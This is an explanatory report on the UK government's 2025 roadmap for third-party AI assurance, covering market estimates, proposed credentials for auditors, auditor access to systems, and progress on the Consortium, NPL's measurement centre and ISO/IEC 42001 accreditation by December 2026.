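# The UK roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance

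## What is third-party AI assurance, and why did the UK want more of it?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a policy paper about independent firms that check AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy, published it on 3 September 2025 with a foreword by Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI. The paper sets out how DSIT would help those firms grow and turn their work into a recognised profession. It creates no legal duty to have an AI system checked.

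DSIT defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that flags suspicious chest X-rays, and the vendor quotes an accuracy figure. The hospital needs to know whose X-rays produced that figure, whether the software misses more disease in some groups of patients than in others, and who will notice if an update makes the software worse. Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test records performance on one dataset, so any buyer has to judge how far the result applies to its own data, workflow and staff. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an earlier plan by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), splits the work into an information problem (getting reliable evidence about the system) and a communication problem (putting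 that evidence in a form the buyer can use).

Several parties could do this for the hospital. The vendor knows the software best, but it also wants the sale. The hospital could run a trial on its own patients if it had staff who knew how to design one. A firm independent of both could also do the testing and report what it finds, which is called third-party assurance. "AI audit" is a narrower term for an independent check of a system, or of how an organisation governs it, against stated criteria. Like the hospital, most organisations buy their AI rather than build it, as the trade body techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

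DSIT's evidence suggests that independence matters to the public, but it comes from focus groups with only 35 people, too few to represent the country. A consultancy held the groups for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), DSIT's first survey of the assurance market. Participants cared as much about who did the assurance as about how it was done, and felt that checks by a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy. Separately, DSIT argues that a developer may tolerate risks that the people affected would not, and so may spend too little on checking.

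### The organisations involved

DSIT wrote the policy and paid for the research behind it, until the government abolished the department in July 2026. Three national bodies make up what officials call the quality infrastructure. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the national standards body and also sells an algorithm-testing service. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) confirms that organisations which test, inspect or certify are competent and impartial. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the national measurement institute, and its specialities include the uncertainty and traceability of test results. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the professional body for computing and now leads the effort to build an assurance profession.

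The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the Institute cannot legally force companies to hand over a model and relies on their goodwill. The Institute's work would also help the hospital very little, because it concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, while DSIT wanted assurance for every organisation that builds, sells or uses an AI system.

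### Why the government turned to a market

The UK has no general AI law, so existing regulators police AI within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office covers systems that handle personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers software that counts as a medical device. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which several of these regulators work together, stresses that its members can investigate firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate. Regulators set requirements and pursue breaches, while the everyday work of producing evidence falls on the firms that make and use AI.

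Many of those firms were unsure how to produce it. The consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries online for DSIT's 2024 report. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulation. Nearly all (98%) knew about risk assessments, which any large business carries out, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

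CDEI proposed a private market in AI assurance in December 2021. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, described the tools and information it would supply as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation". The models for this market were financial audit, product safety and, above all, cyber security, where independent testers and certifiers had grown into an industry that in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and was worth almost £4 billion to the economy. The proposal appealed to ministers who did not want a general AI statute. Assurance firms could supply the evidence that regulators and buyers needed, and could also sell their services abroad.

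Markets of this kind do not reliably grow without help. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary of its study for DSIT, names four barriers to growth. The most familiar is information asymmetry, which means that buyers struggle to tell a rigorous check from a superficial one and outside checkers cannot see inside the developer's system. The second is that assurance has positive externalities. Patients and competitors benefit from a well-tested product without paying for the test, so firms buy less assurance than would be best for everyone. The third is uncertainty about where the AI market is heading, which discourages investment. The fourth is coordination failure, because no firm wants to commit to a method of checking before its customers and rivals have settled on one. These are standard reasons for a government to intervene, but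 they do not determine whether it should use subsidies, standards or compulsion.

### From the 2021 plan to the 2025 roadmap

CDEI's plan named six areas for work: demand, the supply of services, technical standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. CDEI wanted a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026. It also thought a profession would be necessary, but that it was too early to choose between accrediting firms and chartering individuals.

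The centre later became DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In 2024 the unit published an introduction to AI assurance and advice for companies that use AI in recruitment, and ran a competition that gave four teams a total of over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing systems for bias. On 6 November 2024, DSIT published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, in which it promised an online platform of guidance for buyers, a tool to reconcile different countries' terminology, and joint research with what was then the AI Safety Institute. To increase the supply of independent checks, it also promised a roadmap for third-party providers "by the end of the year".

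The roadmap came eight months after that deadline. In the meantime, in January 2025, the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. techUK's *One year on* (2026) ties the roadmap to commitment 29 of that plan. CDEI had presented assurance mainly as part of governing AI well, with a new industry as a welcome result. By 2025, with the government now focused on spreading AI, ministers were presenting assurance first as a way to raise AI adoption and economic growth, so the size of the market became a large part of the case.

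### How big is the market?

According to DSIT's 2024 report, 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed an estimated 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of what a sector produces minus the goods and services it uses up. GVA is smaller than revenue, but *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reported the £1.01 billion as revenue.

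The estimates come from Frontier Economics. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, records a £159,725 award to the firm for AI assurance research between 29 November 2023 and 22 March 2024. If that contract produced the estimates, as its subject and supplier suggest, the figures now labelled "2024" rest largely on data from 2023 or earlier. The count leaves out universities, charities and other non-commercial bodies. It takes in a wide range of activity, from technical testing tools to consultancy and training, and sorts the suppliers into four groups:

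| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

The largest group consists of companies that build AI, whose work a third party is meant to check. DSIT published no count of third-party providers. The closest figure is the 84 specialists, which account for £0.36 billion of the GVA, a little over a third. Adding the diversified firms gives 266, but some of those may sell only training or advice, and the total leaves out developers, which may sometimes test another company's system.

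Many of the 524 firms appear to do little assurance work. Specialists and developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce, which leaves about 500 people across the other 215 firms, or between two and three each on average.

Clark used the figure of 524 in the roadmap's foreword, but DSIT wrote in the introduction that its November 2024 analysis had identified an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap doesn't explain the difference. The figure of 161 doesn't appear in the main text of the 2024 report, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it. Judging by the wording, the most likely explanation is that 161 of the 524 companies operating in the UK market are based in the country. That is an inference, and DSIT should have explained the distinction.

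Other numbers in the 2024 report are also uncertain. DSIT inferred rapid growth from a rise in specialist firms from 17 to 84 in about two years, but the figure of 17 comes from a different study, the government's 2023 survey of the whole AI sector, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. London's share of suppliers is between 47% and 69%. The estimated gap between what suppliers earn and what customers might spend ranges from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The "£1.01 billion" figure is less certain than its precision suggests, as expected for an early estimate of an ill-defined industry.

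### Two projections for 2035

Two forecasts circulate, and they belong to different scenarios.

| GVA in 2035 | Multiple of 2024 | Implied growth a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | about 6.5 | about 18% | The market grows as it did over the previous five years, and many barriers remain |
| £18.8 billion | about 18.6 | about 30% | Barriers to widespread AI adoption fall |

The "six-fold" growth in the UK government's press release for the 2024 report, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, comes from the lower figure. Frontier Economics and the body of the report both treat that figure as the continuation of a trend. Consistent with this, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in his foreword that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion if the government acted. But techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative*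 (2024) presents the six-fold growth itself as dependent on removing market barriers, whereas Frontier projected that the market would grow that much with many of them still in place.

The £18.8 billion figure is harder to trace. It does not appear in the main text of the 2024 report, and DSIT gave no working for it in the roadmap. Ministers also described it inconsistently. In Clark's foreword, the market grows to "over" £18.8 billion, but in the written statement that announced the roadmap to the UK Parliament, the figure is a maximum ("as much as"). BCS and techUK have since repeated the figure, but they took it from the government, so the repetition adds no evidence.

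To reach the higher forecast of £18.8 billion, assurance would have to grow by about 30% every year for 11 years. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the country's entire AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024, well below what the forecast expects from assurance alone. That doesn't rule the forecast out, because the AI sector is growing quickly too, and its revenue rose by about 68% that year. But the forecast depends far more on the growth of AI than on the quality of British auditors. DSIT described assurance as a derivative product, one that people buy because they are buying AI. Roughly £12 billion of the £18.8 billion, the difference between the two scenarios, depends on AI spreading faster. DSIT would say that better assurance helps AI to spread, which may be true, but neither the roadmap nor the main text of the 2024 report quantifies the effect.

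The roadmap's date for the £18.8 billion is 2035, though some commentary gives it as 2030. Reaching that sum by 2030 would require growth of more than 60% a year. The error may come from a separate 2024 forecast by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that AI assurance would be worth over £18 billion a year by 2030.

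## What does the roadmap propose, and why does it start with people?

In the UK government's roadmap, DSIT named four barriers to the growth of third-party assurance and matched each with an action.

| Barrier | The problem, in DSIT's account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers cannot tell how good a service is, and technical standards are unfinished | A consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and later develop a certification or registration scheme |
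| Skills | Firms struggle to find people who know machine learning, law, governance and standards | A skills and competencies framework |
| Information access | Clients hold back material that an assurer needs to see | A map of what each type of service needs to know, leading to guidelines |
| Innovation | New AI capabilities need new tests, and investors have little reason to pay for them | An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round in spring 2026 |

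The consortium would do most of this work. DSIT planned to nominate an organisation to lead it and to bring in professional bodies and members of the quality infrastructure. In its first year, the consortium was to develop the "building blocks" of a profession, including the code of ethics. DSIT set no date for the certification or registration scheme that would follow.

The Fund was separate from the consortium, and DSIT described its purpose in two ways. The roadmap reserves the money for new methods of finding and addressing the risks of highly capable AI systems. The UK government's (2025) online summary of the roadmap focuses the Fund on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. A project could fit both descriptions, but a test for the most advanced models may be of little use to a factory with a simple fault detector.

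The barriers DSIT lists differ from the four that Frontier Economics gave the department. DSIT mostly listed difficulties that suppliers face, and none of its actions deals directly with Frontier's point that firms buy too little assurance because others share the benefit. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found limits on both the supply of assurance and the demand for it, at least in those sectors.

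### How poor is the quality?

DSIT called the quality of British assurance "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance existed, but buyers had trouble judging them, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued one. According to a figure DSIT cited, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

That figure comes from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 tools in detail and found that seven (38.9%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised. Two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the four-fifths rule, which comes from American hiring guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. If a program shortlists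 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70 and the program fails. If it shortlists 41% of women, the ratio is 0.82 and it passes, although a gap of nine percentage points remains. Kaye and Dixon object to "off-label" uses of the rule, in which developers apply a threshold from US employment practice as a general test of fairness in AI.

We can learn little about the British market from their sample. It came mainly from governments and international bodies, and much of it was guidance and questionnaires, which are quite different from the services assurance firms sell. The one British entry, a data protection toolkit, was not among the seven. A mention was enough for a tool to count, so the Monetary Authority of Singapore's entry counted partly because it named SHAP and LIME, in a document that warned they might introduce bias. The OECD's entire catalogue counted as one tool. Another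 of the seven was Singapore's AI Verify. Elsewhere in the roadmap, DSIT cites AI Verify's foundation as an example of other countries' progress in assurance.

Kaye and Dixon showed that official guidance can spread contested metrics. They did not estimate how many assurance tools cause harm, and their count doesn't support the claim DSIT bases on it about tools "on the market". DSIT's evidence supports only its more modest claim that the quality is unclear.

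### Marks for people

DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certify or register the people who do the work, certify the methods they use, or accredit the firms that employ them. To compare them, imagine a ten-person company called Larch that tests recruitment software for bias. A supermarket chain wants to buy a program that ranks job applicants and hires Larch to check it first.

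Professional certification gives people a credential for acquiring defined knowledge or skills, and the government can require accredited trainers to deliver it. In professional registration, an industry authority compares people's existing skills and experience with professional standards and registers those who meet them. Lawyers, teachers and dentists must adhere to such standards to practise. DSIT proposed nothing so strict for AI assurance and let the consortium choose between certification and registration.

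The roadmap's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which set out to give security workers common standards, make the career better known and widen the mix of people who enter it. The Council's Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment is a framework for assessing a person's skills. The Council also defines specialisms within the field, so an employer can look for the right expertise as well as a general credential. The analogy is reasonable, but even in 2019 cyber security employed more than three times the estimated AI assurance workforce. DSIT also cites no evidence that the Council's scheme has improved the quality of security work.

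If Larch's lead auditor were on a register, the supermarket would know that someone outside Larch had judged her competent. If registration came with the code of ethics, she would also have made commitments about her conduct. The supermarket would still not know which bias test she used, whether an unregistered colleague did most of the work, or whether Larch's managers had pressed her to soften the findings.

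DSIT saw two main benefits. Firms could use their employees' credentials to win customers, and newcomers could choose a course with more confidence that it led to a job. There was already some demand. BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had developed certificates in its own field. But a credential needs good training behind it, and the roadmap concedes that the boundaries of the profession are hard to draw when data science, cyber security and privacy all have their own schemes. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard.

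### Marks for methods

Process certification would attach a quality mark to a particular procedure, such as a risk assessment or a bias audit. The roadmap doesn't name an issuer, but certification bodies do this kind of work in other industries. DSIT's example is BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets and is based on technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 for measuring bias. The service audits AI systems and does not certify procedures, but DSIT suggests that a future certificate against ISO/IEC 24027 could show that an auditor's procedure is consistent and repeatable by others.

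This kind of certificate would show the supermarket that Larch measures bias in a recognised way, and that another certified firm should get similar results from the same data. It would not show that Larch had chosen the right test. For example, a certified comparison of men and women would not detect bias against disabled applicants. Someone competent would also still need to interpret the results.

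DSIT expected this route to make services more consistent and to help British firms sell abroad, because the underlying standards are international. Its main worry was cost, and it pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. A 2021 survey found that approval under that scheme took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the expense. The comparison probably overstates the burden, because a product may need a new evaluation when it changes, whereas Larch could certify one bias test and use it for many clients.

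Two other objections are stronger. Assurance firms often combine several procedures to suit a client, so a certificate for one procedure may cover only a small part of the job. Best practice is also unsettled, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. If Larch's certified test relied on the four-fifths rule, the supermarket might take the certificate as proof that experts endorse the rule, and Larch would have a reason to keep using it after better measures appeared.

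### Marks for firms

Accreditation is a judgement UKAS makes about an organisation. If UKAS accredited Larch to test recruitment software for bias, the supermarket would learn more than from either of the other marks, because UKAS would have assessed the firm's independence as well as its ability to do that work. The supermarket still could not assume that every audit by Larch was sound.

However, UKAS needs requirements to assess against, and DSIT thought that assurance services were too new and too varied for a general set. DSIT concluded that the nearest workable option was accredited management-system certification. UKAS accredits a certification body, which then checks whether a firm's management system will deliver a consistent service. UKAS might therefore never visit Larch. A certificate would show the supermarket that Larch had orderly arrangements for training staff, keeping records,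 handling complaints and similar matters, but Larch could still be using a bad bias test.

The roadmap's example makes this harder to follow. UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. That certificate covers how an organisation manages its own AI, so it would suit the vendor of the recruitment software at least as well as Larch. DSIT doesn't specify which standard an assurance firm's management system should meet.

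Buyers can find accredited certification bodies through UKAS's CertCheck service, and accreditation could help British firms win customers abroad. But DSIT judged that there were too few relevant standards for accreditation to do much good in the near term.

A certificate for the recruitment software itself would interest the supermarket more than any of these marks. DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap's scope and said only that its approach would complement such a regime if one emerged. All three routes therefore assess the checker, and a buyer still has to read the audit report to learn about the product.

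### Why people came first

DSIT said it started with people because the market was too immature for process certification and accreditation. The profession was immature too, with no agreed skills framework, code of ethics or settled boundaries, but work on these could begin without technical standards. A consortium can write a code and describe competences while international committees still disagree about how to measure bias, and a competent auditor can change methods as knowledge improves. Describing what auditors need to know would also help with both the shortage of skills and the doubts about quality. DSIT doesn't set out the argument in this form, but it follows from the department's objections to the other routes.

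Credentials for individuals can cover only part of what a good audit requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists three requirements: professional ethics, knowledge of the subject, and rigorous procedures with quality control. A register backed by a code of ethics could address the first two. Training can teach procedure, but Larch as a company has to enforce it, for example by having a second auditor review each report. The three routes are better seen as complementary, and DSIT left room to add the other two later.

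Assurance also covers too many activities for a single credential, so DSIT suggested that certification might start with auditing. Auditors verify trustworthiness independently, which is the main purpose of third-party assurance, and DSIT considered auditing "relatively mature" compared with the rest of assurance. There are also financial audit standards to borrow from, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points to those on evidence, the risk of misstatement and quality management within audit firms.

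Research published since then gives reason to doubt that AI auditing is mature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits that examine an AI system as a whole. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, most had no external, independent auditor, and more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. It covers one branch of auditing and draws on published documents, so commercial practice may be further ahead. DSIT could still be right that auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance, but a certification scheme would have to define good practice as well as test people on it.

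### What an AI auditor needs to know

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on a study of AI auditors to find out which skills the work requires. The roadmap lists the findings but not how many people took part, how the researchers selected them or what they asked. The findings are plausible, but they don't show how widely any view was held.

According to the roadmap, all auditors need to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector they work in. They must also be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society, beyond its technical compliance. People who audit an organisation's governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

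The study also helps explain the shortage. Assurance firms trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Official descriptions of occupations included the relevant skills but did not mention AI audit or show how to combine those skills. Existing qualifications in AI governance, cyber security, data science and internal audit each covered some of the skills, but none offered newcomers a clear route into the job. Accountants and auditors were also considering where to find the basic skills for AI assurance, and ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* describes a conference panel on the subject.

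The consortium could build its framework on existing work. SFIA, which maintains a skills framework for digital jobs, already separates assurance into three layers: engineers build controls into a system, governance staff set expectations and evaluate risk, and independent auditors judge whether the arrangements are adequate. In SFIA's scheme, governance staff need technical literacy, and auditors must be able to question the technology in more depth without being responsible for running it.

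Few people will have all of these skills, which is a problem for any scheme that certifies individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that a firm lacking some of the necessary skills hire subcontractors, with a lead auditor taking responsibility for the whole audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that an audit should state how any missing expertise affects its conclusions. For Larch, this could mean a registered statistician, an employment lawyer on contract and a sentence in the report saying that nobody on the team had worked in retail recruitment. The supermarket would need information about the whole team, which a register of individuals would not provide.

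### Getting access to the system

Even an excellent auditor can do little without information. DSIT lists five kinds that an assurer may need:

- the limits of what the system should do and where people should use it
- its inputs, including training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it
- documents on how the organisation manages and governs it

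Access ranges from documents alone to full "white box" access, which includes the model's inner workings. The level of access determines what Larch can conclude. With documents alone, Larch could check whether the vendor had tested for racial bias, but it would have to trust the vendor's numbers. If Larch could submit invented applications and see how the program ranked them, it could measure selection rates itself. With the training data, it might find the cause of a gap, such as a history of hiring mostly men. With the parameters as well, it could investigate how the model responds to particular details in a CV.

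Companies withhold this material for several reasons. Training data may be commercially valuable, a product launch may take priority over an audit, and some managers don't realise that their system poses risks. Others fear that handing over too much will create security or privacy problems. The roadmap treats this fear as partly justified. Some companies have never kept the records in a usable form. The supermarket has a further problem, because the vendor, which is not Larch's client, holds the model and the training data.

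DSIT considered three remedies. The most technical is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an auditor can examine a system without exposing its contents more widely. The AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, had piloted enclaves for evaluating AI. Enclaves make the most sense when a model is very valuable or the data is very sensitive, but a small software vendor may find them too much trouble.

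The second remedy is transparency standards, but the roadmap appears to misdescribe one of them. It states that IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, "requires" all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. IEEE's (2022) statement of the standard's scope and purpose describes a framework to help developers review their systems and make them more transparent, and does not mention government funding. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe no such rule either in *IEEE P7001*, an account of the draft by people who worked on it. A government could make the standard a condition of funding, but that requirement would come from the government rather than the standard.

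The standard does offer a scale. Winfield and colleagues explain that the draft graded transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For safety certifiers, the lowest passing level requires documents that show how the developer tested the system. Higher levels may require source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. Larch would need to negotiate a similar range of access. But under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a robot with an adequate user manual could comply even if its developer gave an auditor almost nothing. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading.

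DSIT chose the third remedy, guidelines on what clients should share. The consortium would first map the information that each type of assurance requires, so that Larch and the supermarket could agree on access before work began. Guidelines would cost little and might reassure companies that fear sharing too much. But they would give Larch no right to see anything, and DSIT promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into practice. Until DSIT found such levers, the supermarket's best chance of a thorough audit would be to demand access for Larch before signing with the vendor.

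## What had been delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, the government had set up the Consortium and was funding a new research centre. The code of ethics, the skills framework and the work on information access were all still due, and there was no sign that the Fund had held an open grant round. DSIT, which had made the roadmap's commitments, no longer existed. UKAS had moved ahead with its own project and was accrediting firms to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

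### The Consortium

DSIT announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 8 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS leads it. Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, is the chair, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. BCS lists seven other founding members:

- the three bodies of the quality infrastructure: UKAS, BSI and NPL
- the Chartered Quality Institute, the professional body for quality managers
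- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI
- two independent experts, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall

Small assurance firms like the imaginary Larch have no seat in this core group. It includes BSI, which sells assurance, and Smith, who runs a company that helps AI developers comply with EU law, but most businesses have to take part through an industry advisory group led by techUK. techUK promised to bring in "the companies building, buying and deploying AI", which describes Larch's customers better than Larch. The core group also has no regulators, though the Consortium has observers whom BCS does not name.

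The Consortium has five workstreams, each with something to produce in the first year.

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills and knowledge that assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and conduct, and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assurers need to see |
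| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt, and on making British skills and professional standards work abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations on growth and formal recognition |

The first three come directly from the roadmap. The fourth is broader than anything in DSIT's four actions, and the fifth concerns the planned certification or registration scheme.

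For that scheme, the roadmap left the Consortium to choose between certifying people and registering them, and the Consortium seems to be leaning towards registration. BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, and the second workstream has to design the registration process within a year. But the fifth workstream is still meant to explore "certification vs registration". The first-year commitment covers only the design of the process, so by the summer of 2027 there could be rules for joining a register but nobody on it.

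The Consortium is also considering assurance inside organisations, although the roadmap was about third parties. If a register covered both, the compliance staff of a company selling recruitment software could be listed beside Larch's auditors. The two groups might be equally skilled, but only Larch's auditors would be independent of the vendor, so a buyer would need the register to show the difference.

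None of the outputs is late, because the Consortium's year runs to June 2027 at the earliest. Penketh, BCS's head of policy development, described the Consortium as launching in the week of the government reshuffle in late July, which suggests that work began some weeks after the announcement. techUK described the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway" in its programme for a meeting in London on 28 September, a year after the roadmap. One session at the meeting was to test the "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience, so some version of it probably existed by then. There was no sign of a public draft or a consultation on any of the outputs by early December.

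### What happened to the £11 million?

The roadmap promised an £11 million Fund with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Instead, the first large commitment was a single contract with NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million excluding VAT and a four-year term from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. DSIT made the award decision on 7 January and signed the contract with NPL on 21 January, after a standstill period.

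DSIT gave NPL the work directly, without a competition, on the grounds that for technical reasons there was no competition and no reasonable alternative. This is easiest to accept for the research on measurement, since each country has only one national measurement institute. But the contract has four parts:

- a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of new tools for testing AI
- research on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems
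- support for companies that are developing and checking new assurance products
- coordination and knowledge sharing across the assurance sector and with international partners

Universities, industrial research centres or trade bodies could plausibly have competed for the last two.

It is unclear whether the money for the contract came from the Fund. NPL announced the Centre on 29 January as "a cornerstone" of the Fund that would deliver on its objectives, but DSIT's contract notice does not mention the Fund. If the money did come from the Fund, only £500,000 of the £11 million was left for other recipients before VAT. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the whole Fund. If DSIT paid for the Centre from another budget, all of the £11 million could still be available. NPL's wording and the similar size of the contract and the Fund make it more likely that the money came from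 the Fund, but DSIT does not appear to have published an account of the spending.

The spring round probably did not take place. In late September techUK planned a discussion of what the Fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that it had not yet run a round. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, lists the Fund as active in July but describes its grants for research, pilot projects and prototypes in the future tense. The entry closely follows the roadmap, so it is weak evidence of what had happened since. Some of the contract money may still reach assurance firms through NPL, whose invitation to the Centre's launch mentioned "future funding and support opportunities".

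Under the original plan, a firm like Larch could have applied in spring 2026 for money to build a better bias test. Under the arrangement that emerged, it can hope for advice, joint projects and perhaps a later grant from a public laboratory. There is a case for this approach, because small grants to many firms might have produced many tests that nobody could compare, and a lasting institution can work on problems that no single firm has a reason to solve. But DSIT seems not to have explained the change.

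The performance targets are modest for a contract worth an average of £2.6 million a year. Each year NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events or other external engagements. It must also take part in at least three collaborative research projects or industry events in total, and run a similar number of training or outreach events for schools, small businesses or communities. The targets count activity, so NPL could meet all of them even if no assurance firm adopted any of its methods. The full contract may contain stricter requirements that are not in the public notice.

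### What measurement science could add

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers how far measurements can be trusted and compared. NPL maintains the national standards for physical quantities such as mass and length. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL describes applying metrology to AI by defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty in the result, and making tests repeatable and comparable.

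For example, a vendor might tell a hospital that its software for flagging suspicious chest X-rays found 90% of cancers. A metrologist would first ask whether that means 90% of patients with cancer or 90% of individual tumours, since two vendors could quote the same figure for different measures. The figure also depends on how readily the software raises an alarm, because a program that flagged every X-ray would find 100% of cancers but be useless.

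If the vendor tested the software on 100 patients with cancer and it found 90 of them, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94% for its detection rate. A rival that found 94 out of another 100 might be no better, and the hospital could pay more for a difference that was due to chance. Testing on more patients would narrow the interval, but it would not remove other sources of error. The radiologists who labelled the images may have disagreed, the hospital's scanners may be older than those in the test, and the vendor may have updated the software since.

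Traceability is the hardest idea to carry over to AI. A shop's scales are traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons links them to the national standard, with a known uncertainty at each step. NPL provides such links to the international system of units. There is no standard unit of fairness or diagnostic accuracy for such a chain to lead to. The nearest equivalent might be a reference set of X-rays, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, on which every vendor ran its software under the same protocol. This would make the vendors' results comparable, but the X-rays could still differ from those of a hospital's own patients, and developers could tune their products to the set.

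Better measurement would therefore help with the roadmap's "quality" barrier as much as with innovation. With an agreed protocol, the hospital could tell a careful test from a careless one, and an auditor's professional credential would be a more reliable sign of competence. The hospital would still have to decide how many missed cancers it could accept.

### The Centre's first months

NPL spent part of the Centre's first year deciding what to work on. In early September it opened a call for evidence on AI testing, evaluation and assurance, which closed on 9 October. The call focused on methods, measures, tools and infrastructure. It asked assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies which capabilities were missing, what made them hard to provide and where public support would help. Crick explains that the answers would help determine which testing problems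 the Centre tackles first.

Five months into a 48-month contract, the Centre had not settled its priorities. It was asking before deciding, which is sensible for a laboratory that has to choose among hundreds of possible tests.

NPL set the Centre's official launch for 10 November at its site in Teddington, and the event was fully booked. The programme included a presentation of the Centre's strategy and two short talks by NPL scientists on turning general frameworks into "measurement protocols", which suggests the Centre plans to produce such protocols. The panels included the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute, techUK and the assurance company Advai. Wendy Hall, one of the Consortium's two independent experts, appeared as NPL's strategic adviser on AI. NPL is also a member of the Consortium. These close links between the Centre and the Consortium should help the people writing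 the skills framework keep up with changes in testing methods.

### Accreditation moved faster

UKAS's work on ISO/IEC 42001 has produced more visible results than the roadmap's four actions. It was separate from those actions, and DSIT had mentioned it as a pilot already in progress.

When the roadmap came out, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to the end of the pilot and 12 more working on their applications. Its assessors were watching these bodies carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI was the first to gain UKAS accreditation, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). The Dutch accreditation body had already accredited it. At least two more of the original seven have followed, ISOQAR and LRQA. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. UKAS states in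 *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* that the pilot is over, applications remain open and its ordinary operations team now handles the assessments.

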